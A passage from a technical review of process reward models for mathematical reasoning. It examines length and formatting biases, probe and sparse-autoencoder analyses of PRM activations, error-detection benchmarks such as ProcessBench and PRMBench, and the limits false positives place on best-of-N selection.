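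### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest explanation is that the PRMs differ, since Zheng and colleagues trained the one in their main experiment themselves. But they also tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, whose scores hardly changed in PRM-BiasBench. The solutions Qwen2.5-Math-PRM selected from the Llama policy's MATH500 outputs had an average length of 595.2, compared with 458.9 for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. With the correction, the average fell to 330.6 and accuracy rose from 45.0% to 49.0%.

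This doesn't prove that the Qwen PRM has a length bias, because a length penalty would shorten the selected solutions even if the original scores ignored length. The average length of all 16 candidates would be a better reference, because it is the length expected from random selection.

The edits also differ, since PRM-BiasBench includes no duplicated text and uses edits written by GPT-4o rather than DeepSeek-V3. A PRM might respond to repeated equations, or to one model's style, without responding to length in general.

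The two studies also measure different things. Zheng and colleagues plot the scores of individual steps, while Tiwari and colleagues report one score per solution, either the lowest or the last step score depending on the PRM. If lengthening raises the score of a step that is neither the lowest nor the last, the solution's score may stay the same.

Small differences in score can still decide which solution best-of-N selects. If a solution scores 0.990 and a longer version of it scores 0.991, best-of-N selects the longer one. Such near-ties were probably common in Zheng and colleagues' test, because a penalty of only 0.01 per 100 tokens made the selected solutions much shorter. But near-ties can't fully reconcile the results, since wordier solutions scored slightly lower on average in PRM-BiasBench.

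The score plot in *CoLD* is evidence that some PRMs favour longer steps. PRM-BiasBench is better evidence of how large this effect is, at least for the two PRMs it covers.

### A judge that is stricter on long steps

Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) found the opposite pattern in *LUCID*. They had GPT-5-mini judge 594,690 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound. (Their settings list the version as gpt-5.4-mini.) GPT-5-mini is a prompted general language model, not a trained PRM, so its behaviour is not direct evidence about PRMs.

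They compared how often the judge and the human annotators accepted steps of different lengths.

| Step length (characters) | Number of steps | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 93,250 | 90.4% | 80.3% | −10.1 |
| 50–100 | 253,448 | 91.7% | 85.0% | −6.7 |
| 100–200 | 229,984 | 91.3% | 83.7% | −7.6 |
| 200–500 | 17,820 | 92.1% | 62.2% | −29.9 |

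The few steps longer than 500 characters also had differences of about −30 points. The judge's strictness therefore increases sharply at about 200 characters rather than growing steadily with length.

These are different steps, not longer and shorter versions of the same step, so other things vary with length, including position. Murugaboopathy and colleagues note that long steps tend to come late. The judge accepted slightly more steps than the humans did in the first fifth of a solution (+2.7 points), but far fewer in the last fifth (−32.2 points).

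The separate tables for length and position allow a rough check. If long steps occurred at the same positions as other steps, position alone would produce a difference of only about −8 points. For position alone to produce −30, about 85% of the long steps would have to fall in the last fifth and the rest in the fourth fifth, where the difference is −17.2. Long steps would then make up about a third of the last fifth and not appear in the first three. That pattern is unlikely, so position probably explains only part of the difference.

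The difference also varies with the type of step. In the last fifth, it was −43.9 points for steps that restate earlier content and −12.0 for steps that set up the problem. The human labels could also contribute, if annotators checked long steps less carefully and accepted too many of them.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues use such comparisons to correct the judge. Their method, LUCID, adds a short description of the judge's errors to the prompt, including how far its acceptance rate falls below the humans', and has it judge again. On 1,000 test steps, this reduced the overall gap between the two rates from 7.8 to 0.9 points. The judge became more lenient but only slightly better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. On a sample with equal numbers of each, its accuracy rose from 57.1% to 58.3%.

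### Longer steps and longer solutions

A solution can be long because its steps are wordy or because it has many of them. Zheng and colleagues' edits changed how wordy the steps were but not how many there were. Ma and colleagues noticed that their searches tended towards solutions with fewer steps.

They suspected the tree search, but step value could produce the same tendency even if the search has no flaw. Suppose a policy gets each calculation in the markers problem right 90% of the time. If the first step contains only 4 × 12 = 48, two calculations remain, so its value is 0.9² = 0.81. If it also contains 48 − 18 = 30, only one remains and its value is 0.9. A PRM that estimates value accurately would favour the longer step, which leads to a solution with fewer steps. The training pairs could strengthen this tendency if they often compare a node near the end of a solution with one near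 the beginning.

Selecting solutions by their lowest step score can also favour those with fewer steps, even if a step's length doesn't affect its score. Suppose a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 5% of valid steps, independently of one another. The chance of at least one such score is 23% in a solution with five valid steps and 40% in one with ten.

### A test that isolates length

To measure length bias, researchers could take a few hundred valid and invalid steps from early, middle and late positions in solutions. They would prepare four versions of each step: the original, a rewording of the same length, a shorter version and a longer version. People who don't know the scores should check every version, not just those with large changes. Researchers should change only one step at a time and keep the problem and earlier steps identical.

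The analysis should use the gap between the "correct" and "incorrect" logits instead of the score, to avoid the ceiling at 1. For version $v$ of step $i$, the gap $g_{iv}$ could follow a simple model:

$$g_{iv} = a_i + \beta \log_2 \ell_{iv} + \gamma\, w_{iv} + \varepsilon_{iv}$$

Here $a_i$ is the baseline for step $i$, $\ell_{iv}$ is its length in tokens, $w_{iv}$ is 1 for a rewritten version and 0 for the original, and $\varepsilon_{iv}$ is the remaining variation. The length bias $\beta$ is the change in the gap when a step doubles in length, and $\gamma$ is the effect of rewriting. If $\beta$ is 0.2, doubling the length raises a score of 0.50 to 0.55 but a score of 0.982 only to 0.985. Estimating $\beta$ separately for valid and invalid steps would show whether extra words make errors harder to detect.

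For PRMs trained on step value, the researchers should also run rollouts from each version of the step to check whether the longer wording raises the step's value as well as its score.

A second test could split the same text into different numbers of steps, which would isolate the effect of step count. A third could run best-of-N on unedited solutions, with and without a correction for the measured $\beta$, to show how many wrong selections length bias causes in normal use.

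## What the reward model's internal activations show

The experiments so far changed the text that a PRM receives and recorded the new score. Researchers can also look at the PRM's activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to the score. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* to find out why Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Zhang and colleagues trained on filtered labels, helped some policies and not others.

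### Guided search with long-thinking models

Dontsov and colleagues ran guided search with seven policies, keeping the highest-scoring of five candidates at each step. Four policies were standard mathematical models, which write a solution straight through. The other three were long-thinking models, trained to try ideas, check them and change course before giving a final solution. The table shows percentage accuracy for a single ordinary solution, then with the PRM choosing the steps.

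| Policy | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Standard* | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| *Long-thinking* | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
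| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

The standard models improved in all 12 comparisons, by up to 75% of their starting accuracy. The long-thinking models lost accuracy in eight of nine, by up to 14%. DeepSeekMath improved even though its developers had also used reinforcement learning, so Dontsov and colleagues suspect that the thinking style, rather than reinforcement learning itself, causes the losses.

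The ninth comparison contradicts the paper's claim that the PRM consistently fails to help long-thinking models. With the PRM's guidance, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, the largest gain in the table. It reached 41.5%, well above the 32% of problems for which at least one of four ordinary solutions was right. No other guided result passed that mark. The 41.5% may be a misprint. If it is correct, the PRM greatly helped one of the three long-thinking models on one benchmark.

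Most of the losses are small. On the 500 problems of MATH500, GPT-OSS-20B lost 2.0 points, about one standard error, and the DeepSeek model lost 4.6, about two. Eight losses out of nine make slight harm plausible, but the contrast with the standard models' gains is better supported.

### Predicting the score from an early layer

A linear probe is a regression that predicts some quantity from the activations of one layer. If $h$ is the list of activations for a step, the predicted score is

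$$\hat r = w^\top h + b$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on one set of steps and test the prediction on another. The usual measure of success is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \hat r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the PRM's actual score for step $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average score. A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and a probe that always predicts the average has an $R^2$ of 0. For example, suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probe predicts 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The squared errors add up to 0.04 and the squared distances from the average to 0.50, so $R^2$ is 0.92.

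Dontsov and colleagues sampled 12,000 steps from each policy and fitted a probe at every layer of the PRM, using five sixths of the steps for fitting and the rest for testing. For steps from standard models, the probes' $R^2$ started near zero and peaked in the second half of the network. For steps from long-thinking models, it was already above 0.6 at the second layer and kept rising. They conclude that the PRM scores long-thinking text by shallow pattern matching, because such an early layer has done little processing.

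A high $R^2$ at an early layer can also arise if long-thinking text mixes two kinds of steps. The Qwen3-8B solution that Dontsov and colleagues print begins with a long stretch of informal thinking and ends with a tidy solution under headings. Suppose half the steps are thinking, with an average score of 0.3, and half belong to the tidy solution, with an average of 0.9, and that scores within each half have a standard deviation of 0.2. The total variance is then 0.13, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between the halves. A probe that only identified which half a step came from would have an $R^2$ of 0.09 / 0.13, or 0.69, even if the score differences within each half depended entirely on the mathematics.

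Fitting separate probes to the thinking and the final solution would test this, as would a regression on simple text properties such as step length and punctuation. If that regression predicted the scores as well as the layer 2 probe does, the probe would have found nothing beyond those properties. Whatever the result, a probe shows only that a layer contains information related to the score. Later layers may compute the score from something else that varies with that information.

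### Splitting activations into features

A single activation is hard to interpret because it usually helps represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers have also used this tool on other reward models. For example, *SAFER* (2025) describes using it to search one for safety-related features.

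An encoder $E$ turns the activations $x$ at one token into a list of feature strengths $z = E(x)$, most of which are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from them as $\hat x = D(z)$. The standard training objective is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. Dontsov and colleagues enforced sparsity more directly by keeping only the strongest features in each batch, about 60 per token. To find out what a feature represents, a person reads the passages where it is most active.

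They trained one autoencoder for each of the PRM's 28 layers, with 32,768 features each, on 800 million tokens written by a standard Qwen model and by DeepSeek-R1. They analysed the features of layer 15, near the middle. For each feature $f$ they computed a preference score

$$\text{Score}_f = \frac{\bar a_f^{\,\text{long}}}{\bar a_f^{\,\text{long}} + \bar a_f^{\,\text{standard}}}$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average strength per token in each kind of text. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A feature that is equally active in both scores 0.5. One with averages of 0.14 and 0.06 scores 0.7.

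With three benchmarks, the three long-thinking models gave nine collections of text and the four standard models gave twelve. Pairing each long-thinking collection with each standard one gave 108 comparisons. A feature qualified if its score averaged above 0.7 across 72 of these comparisons and exceeded 0.7 in at least 80% of them, and if it then passed a statistical test on the other 36.

Dontsov and colleagues judged that ten of the 50 qualifying features respond to mathematical content or to the structure of mathematical writing. For example, one is active on terms such as "remainder" and "slope". They judged that the other 40, or 80%, respond to whitespace, Unicode characters, punctuation and similar details. They consider this direct evidence that the PRM relies on style instead of evaluating the mathematics.

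### What the 80% describes

Features were selected for being more active in one kind of text than in the other, without using the PRM's score. Long-thinking text differs from standard solutions in its line breaks and punctuation, and a network that represents its input will have features for such differences whether or not those features influence its output. The 80% therefore describes how the two kinds of text differ, as represented in one layer of the PRM.

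The percentage also lacks a comparison. Dontsov and colleagues set aside 99% of the features because they scored below 0.1, which they describe as minimal power to discriminate, although a feature with minimal power would score near 0.5. A feature scores below 0.1 if it is almost inactive in both kinds of text or at least nine times as active in standard solutions. Features that are more active in standard solutions distinguish the texts very well, and if 80% of them also respond to formatting, the PRM's treatment of long-thinking text is not unusual.

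Two details weaken the analysis further. All 108 comparisons combine the same 21 collections, so the 36 validation comparisons mostly reuse averages from the other 72, unless the researchers sampled new solutions for each comparison. The "Unicode" group also includes features for mathematical symbols, Greek letters and special operators, and a feature that responds to "≤" may well help the PRM follow an argument.

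This kind of selection can easily pick up surface differences. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 high-reward with 1,000 low-reward solutions and found features that separated them cleanly. But 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, against 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier given only a solution's length, whether its reasoning block was closed and whether it had a boxed answer ranked a high-reward solution above a low-reward one about 70% of the time. They concluded that the features mostly reflected whether a solution was complete. The study is small and reports single runs, but its control is easy to run and would suit the PRM features too.

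The autoencoder itself may add to the problem by missing varied patterns that the network does represent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Ma and colleagues who removed the prose) analysed a simplified case in which reasoning text contains a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a varied component spread over many directions. With the objective above and directions at right angles to each other, the best code shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, a cue with strength 1.0 in one direction keeps 0.8. A component of the same overall strength, spread evenly over 100 directions, has a strength of 0.1 in each and disappears. Ma, Liang and colleagues derive a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the strongest features.

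In ordinary language models, inserting a few associated tokens into non-reasoning text activated 45% to 90% of the features that others would have labelled "reasoning features", across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. If the PRM's autoencoder has the same bias towards features that respond to particular tokens, we should expect a high share of formatting features even if the PRM follows the mathematics.

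### Other reasons the search might fail

In guided search, the same policy writes all five candidates from the same prefix, so they probably share much of their style. Formatting can mislead the search only where it differs between the candidates. The comparison of long-thinking with standard text does not measure those differences.

The division into steps may matter more. Dontsov and colleagues ended a step at every double newline, as Qwen recommends for this PRM. Long-thinking models use paragraph breaks differently, so a "step" may be a passing doubt or half of a check. In one of the printed solutions, the DeepSeek model writes a formula for an alternating sum, verifies it for $n = 1$, and replaces it after it fails for $n = 2$. This is sensible work, even though it includes a false formula. A PRM trained to find the first error might give low scores to everything after the formula, which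 would leave little basis for choosing among later steps.

*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) reports a related test in which the 72-billion-parameter version of the PRM scored DeepSeek-R1's and a Google thinking model's solutions to 1,000 problems, also split at double newlines. The score distributions overlapped heavily, though DeepSeek-R1's scores were somewhat higher on average. This suggests that the PRM is poor at telling better solutions from worse ones, but the two models' solutions may also have been of similar quality.

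Long-thinking models also recover from many of their errors. *Athena* (2025), which presents a PRM for problems with images, used such a model to run the rollouts, and as a result more than 98% of steps were labelled correct. If a policy can repair almost any step, choosing between steps has little effect on the final answer, so even a perfect judge of validity would raise accuracy only slightly. This could explain why accuracy did not improve, but it would not explain a real drop.

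Researchers could choose candidates at random as a control. They could also repeat the search with longer steps that end only when the policy has finished a check or changed its approach. If the longer steps raised accuracy, the original division into steps would explain at least part of the failure.

### Whether PRMs prefer familiar patterns

*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question of style differently. It compares two PRMs trained from Qwen2.5-72B, one on mathematics and one on programming, at choosing among answers to programming problems. The mathematics PRM did better in eight of 12 comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. On LiveCodeBench, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 14.2% to 22.6%, while the programming PRM raised it to 18.7%.

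To find out what carries over, they compared responses by the parts of a reference model that each one engages. For every weight $\theta_i$ in that model and every response $s$, they computed

$$A_i(s) = \left| \theta_i \, \frac{\partial F(\theta_i, s)}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

which estimates how much the model's output $F$ would change without that weight. Two responses count as similar if the same weights matter for both. Unselected mathematics and programming responses had a similarity of 26.75. When each PRM selected responses in its own field, the similarity rose to 30.95. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that PRMs prefer responses with similar reasoning patterns.

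This would fit the idea that a PRM scores text by how closely it resembles the PRM's training data, but the study did not compare the selected responses with that data. Selecting responses in only one field also raised their similarity to unselected responses from the other, to 29.07 or 29.42 depending on the field. The PRMs may simply have removed confused or incomplete responses. Measuring the similarity of randomly chosen correct responses would show how much of the increase comes from correctness alone.

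Two other results suggest that PRMs can sometimes work on responses written in a long-thinking style. In an example from Chen and colleagues, responses that reconsider earlier work scored higher. The mathematics PRM also raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early long-thinking model, from 36.1% to 41.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 84.8% to 89.6% on HumanEval+. But these PRMs chose among complete answers to programming problems, which may be easier than choosing the next paragraph of a long train of thought.

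### Switching the features off

To learn whether the formatting features influence the score, researchers have to change those features inside the network and recompute the score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a component's effect as the output before an intervention minus the output after it. Nadaf (2026) argues in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, that such interventions should accompany any analysis that only observes activations.

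Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, provide a method. They worked with five general reward models, which developers train on preferences between whole responses. To find a direction that represents length, they averaged the final-layer activations for wordy correct answers and for concise ones, and took the difference. They scaled it to length 1, giving $p$, and removed it from each new activation $h$:

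$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the entire component of $h$ along $p$. If the model computes its reward as $w_r^\top h$, this lowers the reward by $(p^\top h)(w_r^\top p)$. A direction orthogonal to $w_r$ therefore has no effect on the reward, however well it distinguishes two kinds of text. The count of 40 features doesn't rule out that they have no such effect.

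For one reward model, the removal raised the share of wordy correct answers that scored above an incorrect one from 56.2% to 75.5%. The share for concise correct answers hardly changed (81.2% before, 81.9% after). The removal also worked for expressions of uncertainty, and partly for an answer's position in a list.

Fein and colleagues consider a preference for a particular model's style too complex for this method, which would make it harder to correct a PRM on long-thinking text. Their own evidence for this is less clear. They trained classifiers to detect style from the activations and measured the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one. Removing one direction reduced this chance from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

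Removing directions from a reward model's activations can also destroy useful information. When Fein and colleagues completely removed the confidence directions from one reward model, the correlation between the statements of confidence it preferred and correctness fell from 0.350 to 0.129. When they removed the directions only partially ($\alpha = 0.5$), the correlation was 0.353.

For the Qwen PRM, researchers could intervene on the 40 features directly. At layer 15, they would replace each activation $x$ by

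$$x' = x + \sum_{f} (\tilde z_f - z_f)\, d_f$$

where $z_f$ is the feature's current strength, $\tilde z_f$ its average strength in standard solutions and $d_f$ its direction in the decoder. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The later layers then compute a new score.

The test needs steps from both long-thinking and standard solutions, with human judgements of whether each step is valid. It also needs two controls, which repeat the replacement on the ten mathematical features and on 40 randomly chosen features that change the activations by a similar amount. If replacing the formatting features changes the score no more than replacing the random ones, the PRM does not rely on the formatting features. If it shifts the scores of all five candidates equally, the PRM responds to formatting, but this does not affect the search.

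The replacement would strongly support Dontsov and colleagues' explanation if it reordered the candidates, brought the scores closer to the human judgements and raised the accuracy of guided search, without making the PRM worse on standard solutions. Since the 40 features may not cover every effect of formatting, researchers should also apply Fein and colleagues' method to pairs of steps with identical mathematics but different line breaks and symbols. The difference between the two versions' average activations would represent only formatting, rather than also including the other differences between DeepSeek-R1's writing and a textbook solution.

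## Missed errors and what they cost when solutions are selected by score

A PRM can accept an invalid step (a false positive) or reject a valid one (a false negative). The benchmarks ProcessBench and PRMBench count these mistakes by comparing a PRM's verdicts with known errors. Their results often conflict with best-of-N accuracy, which most earlier studies used to evaluate PRMs.

### Finding the first error

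*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the Zheng and colleagues who wrote *CoLD*) contains 3,400 solutions generated by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The problems come from GSM8K (400 solutions), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (1,000 each). In each part, half the solutions have a correct final answer. The PRM must identify the first step that contains an error, or report that there is none.

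One example problem is to find the angle *n* between 0° and 180° with cos *n* = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which gives 28° instead of 152°. A PRM passes this case only if it accepts the first two steps and rejects the third.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean introduced earlier:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ec}{e + c}$$

where $e$ is the accuracy on flawed solutions and $c$ the accuracy on flawless ones. This mean punishes a PRM that accepts nearly everything. On Omni-MATH, the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on *Math-Shepherd* data accepted 95.0% of the flawless solutions but found only 4.0% of the errors. Its F1 score is 7.7, while the plain average would be 49.5.

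Some PRMs output scores without a natural cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect". For these, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on GSM8K and used it for all four parts of the benchmark. With this threshold, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM accepted 82.9% of the flawless GSM8K solutions but 31.9% of those from OlympiadBench. Its low result on OlympiadBench may be partly due to a threshold that does not suit harder problems.

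The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. At least three had to agree on the location of the first error, and the researchers discarded a solution if no three of five annotators agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, probably including many of the hardest to judge. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%.

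According to the annotations, 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one error, compared with 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

### Detecting planted errors

ProcessBench does not record what kind of error a solution contains, so Song, Su and colleagues (2025) planted errors of known types to build *PRMBench*. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert one of eight types of error into each, which gave 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, to test whether a PRM accepts different routes to the same answer.

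Their PRMScore is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising valid steps and one for detecting faulty ones. Random guessing scores 50. The table compares people with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller PRM that Zhang and colleagues released.

| Category | What is wrong with the step | People | Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | The solution does not need it. | 80.2 | 49.0 |
| Circular logic | It leads back to an earlier step. | 81.7 | 55.1 |
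| Factual error | It contradicts an established fact. | 84.8 | 71.8 |
| Inconsistency | It conflicts with another step. | 85.0 | 67.3 |
| Wrong domain | It uses a rule that holds only elsewhere. | 81.3 | 66.3 |
| Overconfidence | It states a falsehood with great confidence. | 86.1 | 78.5 |
| Missing condition | It leaves out a necessary premise. | 81.6 | 57.6 |
| Deception | It looks right but contains a subtle change. | 82.1 | 69.1 |
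| Several solutions | Nothing. | 96.2 | 99.7 |
| Overall | | 83.8 | 65.5 |

The Qwen PRM did best on false statements and worst on steps that are redundant or lack a premise. PRMBench counts a redundant step as an error even when it is valid, like a second 4 × 12 = 48 in the markers problem, so the benchmark partly measures conciseness.

The labels for planted errors are also less certain than human annotations of natural errors. Volunteers checked 10% of the cases and judged just over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. If the rest of the benchmark is similar, several hundred cases have doubtful labels.

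### Why best-of-N can hide missed errors

A PRM that locates errors well does not necessarily select better solutions. Zhang and colleagues compared several reward models on both tasks. In the best-of-8 test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy, % | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
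| *Experimental PRMs, 7B* | | |
| Rollout labels | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge's labels | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| *Released models* | | |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen ORM, 72B | 68.9 | 38.9 |

The three experimental PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two tests, although their best-of-8 results are within one point of each other. All three did worse than majority voting, which reached 66.2%. The contrast is clearest between the two 72-billion-parameter models, where the ORM selected solutions almost as well as the PRM but was only half as good at locating errors.

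One reason is that best-of-N rewards right answers regardless of how the policy reached them. Suppose that for the markers problem, solution A has 48 − 18 = 36 and then 36 ÷ 3 = 10, while solution B has 48 − 18 = 30 and then 30 ÷ 3 = 11. A contains two errors and B only one, but A has the right answer. A PRM that scores the solution with fewer errors higher selects B, which counts as wrong. A scorer that only recognises the right answer selects A, which counts as correct.

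Many PRMs also fail to detect such cases. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM found the error in 53.9% of them on average, and the Skywork PRM of the same size in 27.8%. These averages weight the benchmark's four parts equally, although GSM8K contributes only seven cases. Weighting every solution equally gives about 56% for Qwen and 17% for Skywork, a wider gap.

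The third reason is that selection by some PRMs depends mostly on the final answer. With the product or minimum rule, the lowest step score largely determines a solution's score. For four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested, including the Skywork PRM and the original *Math-Shepherd* PRM, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. They see this as a shift from evaluating the process to evaluating the outcome. This pattern is partly expected of a model that estimates step value, because a finished solution with a wrong answer has a value of exactly 0, while the policy might still have reached the correct answer from an earlier prefix. Either way, a good best-of-N result from such a PRM is weak evidence that it scores intermediate steps accurately.

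Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch when seven PRMs chose among eight solutions from QwQ. The correlation between PRMScore and best-of-8 accuracy was −0.05. Among the 20 pairs of PRMs with different PRMScores, the better error detector was the better selector in ten and the worse selector in ten. The two abilities may still be related, because the average accuracies ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1% and chance could easily have changed their order.

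For this reason, the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting a step-level score alongside outcome accuracy. Step supervision still seems to matter for step-level scores. In the ProcessBench comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the Qwen PRM had the best overall result, which the paper attributes to additional large-scale step supervision.

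### How often PRMs accept invalid steps

An F1 score does not show which kind of mistake a PRM makes more often. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports the rate of each kind on PRMBench, with figures for ReasonEval and GPT-4o taken from Song and colleagues.

| Model | PRMScore | Invalid steps rejected, % | Valid steps accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
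| ReasonEval-7B | 60.0 | 21.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 65.5 | 30.66 | 95.36 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 64.3 | 50.89 | 83.29 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 58.2 | 82.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 50.5 | 73.92 | 52.25 |

The Qwen PRM accepts 69.34% of the steps that PRMBench labels as faulty. Roughly 27% of the faulty steps are redundant or circular, judging by the average number of errors in each category. Even if the Qwen PRM accepts all of these, it must still accept about 58% of the rest, so the benchmark's broad definition of an error does not explain the high rate.

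Agrawal and colleagues conclude that existing PRMs consistently accept too many steps. GenPRM, which writes out its reasoning before judging each step, is an exception in their own table. It misses only about a quarter of the invalid steps but rejects almost half of the valid ones. Song and colleagues found another exception, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, which accepted 30.1% of valid steps and rejected 79.7% of invalid ones.

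Such differences may come largely from the models' different thresholds for accepting a step. Averaging the two rates gives 63.0% for the Qwen PRM and 63.1% for GenPRM, so under this measure they are about equally good at telling valid from invalid steps. A difference in thresholds may also explain why Song and colleagues list the Skywork PRM's PRMScore as 36.2 beside these acceptance rates but as 65.1 in their main results.

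Agrawal and colleagues trace the problem to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are labeled correct, but only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. A solution with nine valid steps and one invalid step is wrong as a whole, but it adds nine "correct" labels to the training data and only one "incorrect" label.

A PRM trained on such data should tend to accept a step when the text doesn't indicate whether it is correct, because the best estimate from PRM800K is then a 73% chance that it is, which is above a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold would correct this tendency without retraining. The imbalance in PRM800K can't directly explain the behaviour of the Qwen PRM, because Zhang and colleagues trained that model on their own filtered rollout labels. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how balanced those labels were.

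### The limit on best-of-N

False positives are particularly costly in best-of-N because sampling more solutions also produces more wrong solutions that the PRM accepts. Agrawal and colleagues show this with a simplified reward model that either accepts or rejects each solution. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's solutions that are correct, $a$ the share of wrong solutions that the model accepts, and $b$ the share of correct solutions that it rejects. It then accepts a randomly sampled solution with probability

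$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

The first term covers correct solutions and the second covers wrong ones. The chance that it accepts at least one of $N$ solutions is $1-(1-q)^N$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. If best-of-N picks at random among the accepted solutions, the chance of picking a correct one therefore approaches

$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b) + (1-p)a}$$

When the model never rejects a correct solution ($b = 0$), this becomes

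$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)a}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the solutions are correct and that the step-level false-positive rates on PRMBench apply to whole solutions. With the Qwen PRM's rate, $a = 0.693$, the limit is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.693), or 0.38. With $a = 0.471$, the rate after Agrawal and colleagues' retraining, it is 0.48. More samples do not raise either limit. At the higher rate, the chance that the model rejects all of four solutions is only 0.2%, so best-of-4 is already practically at the limit.

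Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with false negatives, which they say only slow the search. That is true if $a = 0$, because any accepted solution is then correct and the search only has to find one. If the model accepts some wrong solutions, rejecting correct ones also lowers the limit. The retraining raised the false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. With these rates included, the two limits in the example become 0.37 and 0.44, so the improvement shrinks from ten points to seven.

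The theorem requires independent samples from one policy, a large $N$ and an acceptance rate that doesn't vanish. It also assumes yes-or-no verdicts, whereas best-of-N with a real PRM keeps the solution with the highest score, so its accuracy depends on how reliable the highest scores are. If 30% of solutions are correct, and a PRM scores 10% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones above 0.99, a choice among these high-scoring solutions is right 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.007) = 81% of the time. With a PRM for which those rates are 2% and 5%, the choice is right only 15% of the time, which is worse than picking a solution at random. The two PRMs could still have the same false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5.

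Problems also differ in difficulty. If the policy solves half the problems 60% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is still 30%. With $a = 0.693$, the limit is 0.68 on the first half and 0 on the second, which averages to 0.34 rather than 0.38.

### Training on pairs of steps

To reduce false positives, Agrawal and colleagues retrain existing PRMs on pairs of steps, a method they call PRISM. Both steps in a pair continue the same prefix, but one is valid and the other is not. The loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

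$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)$$

where $r^+$ is the valid step's score, $r^-$ is the invalid step's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Scores of 0.85 and 0.80 give a loss of 0.67, and a wider gap would lower it. Ordinary training treats the two steps separately. Its loss on the valid step would be only 0.16, but on the invalid step it would be 1.61, so it would push the second score hard towards 0. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this can suppress sound reasoning that the two steps have in common.

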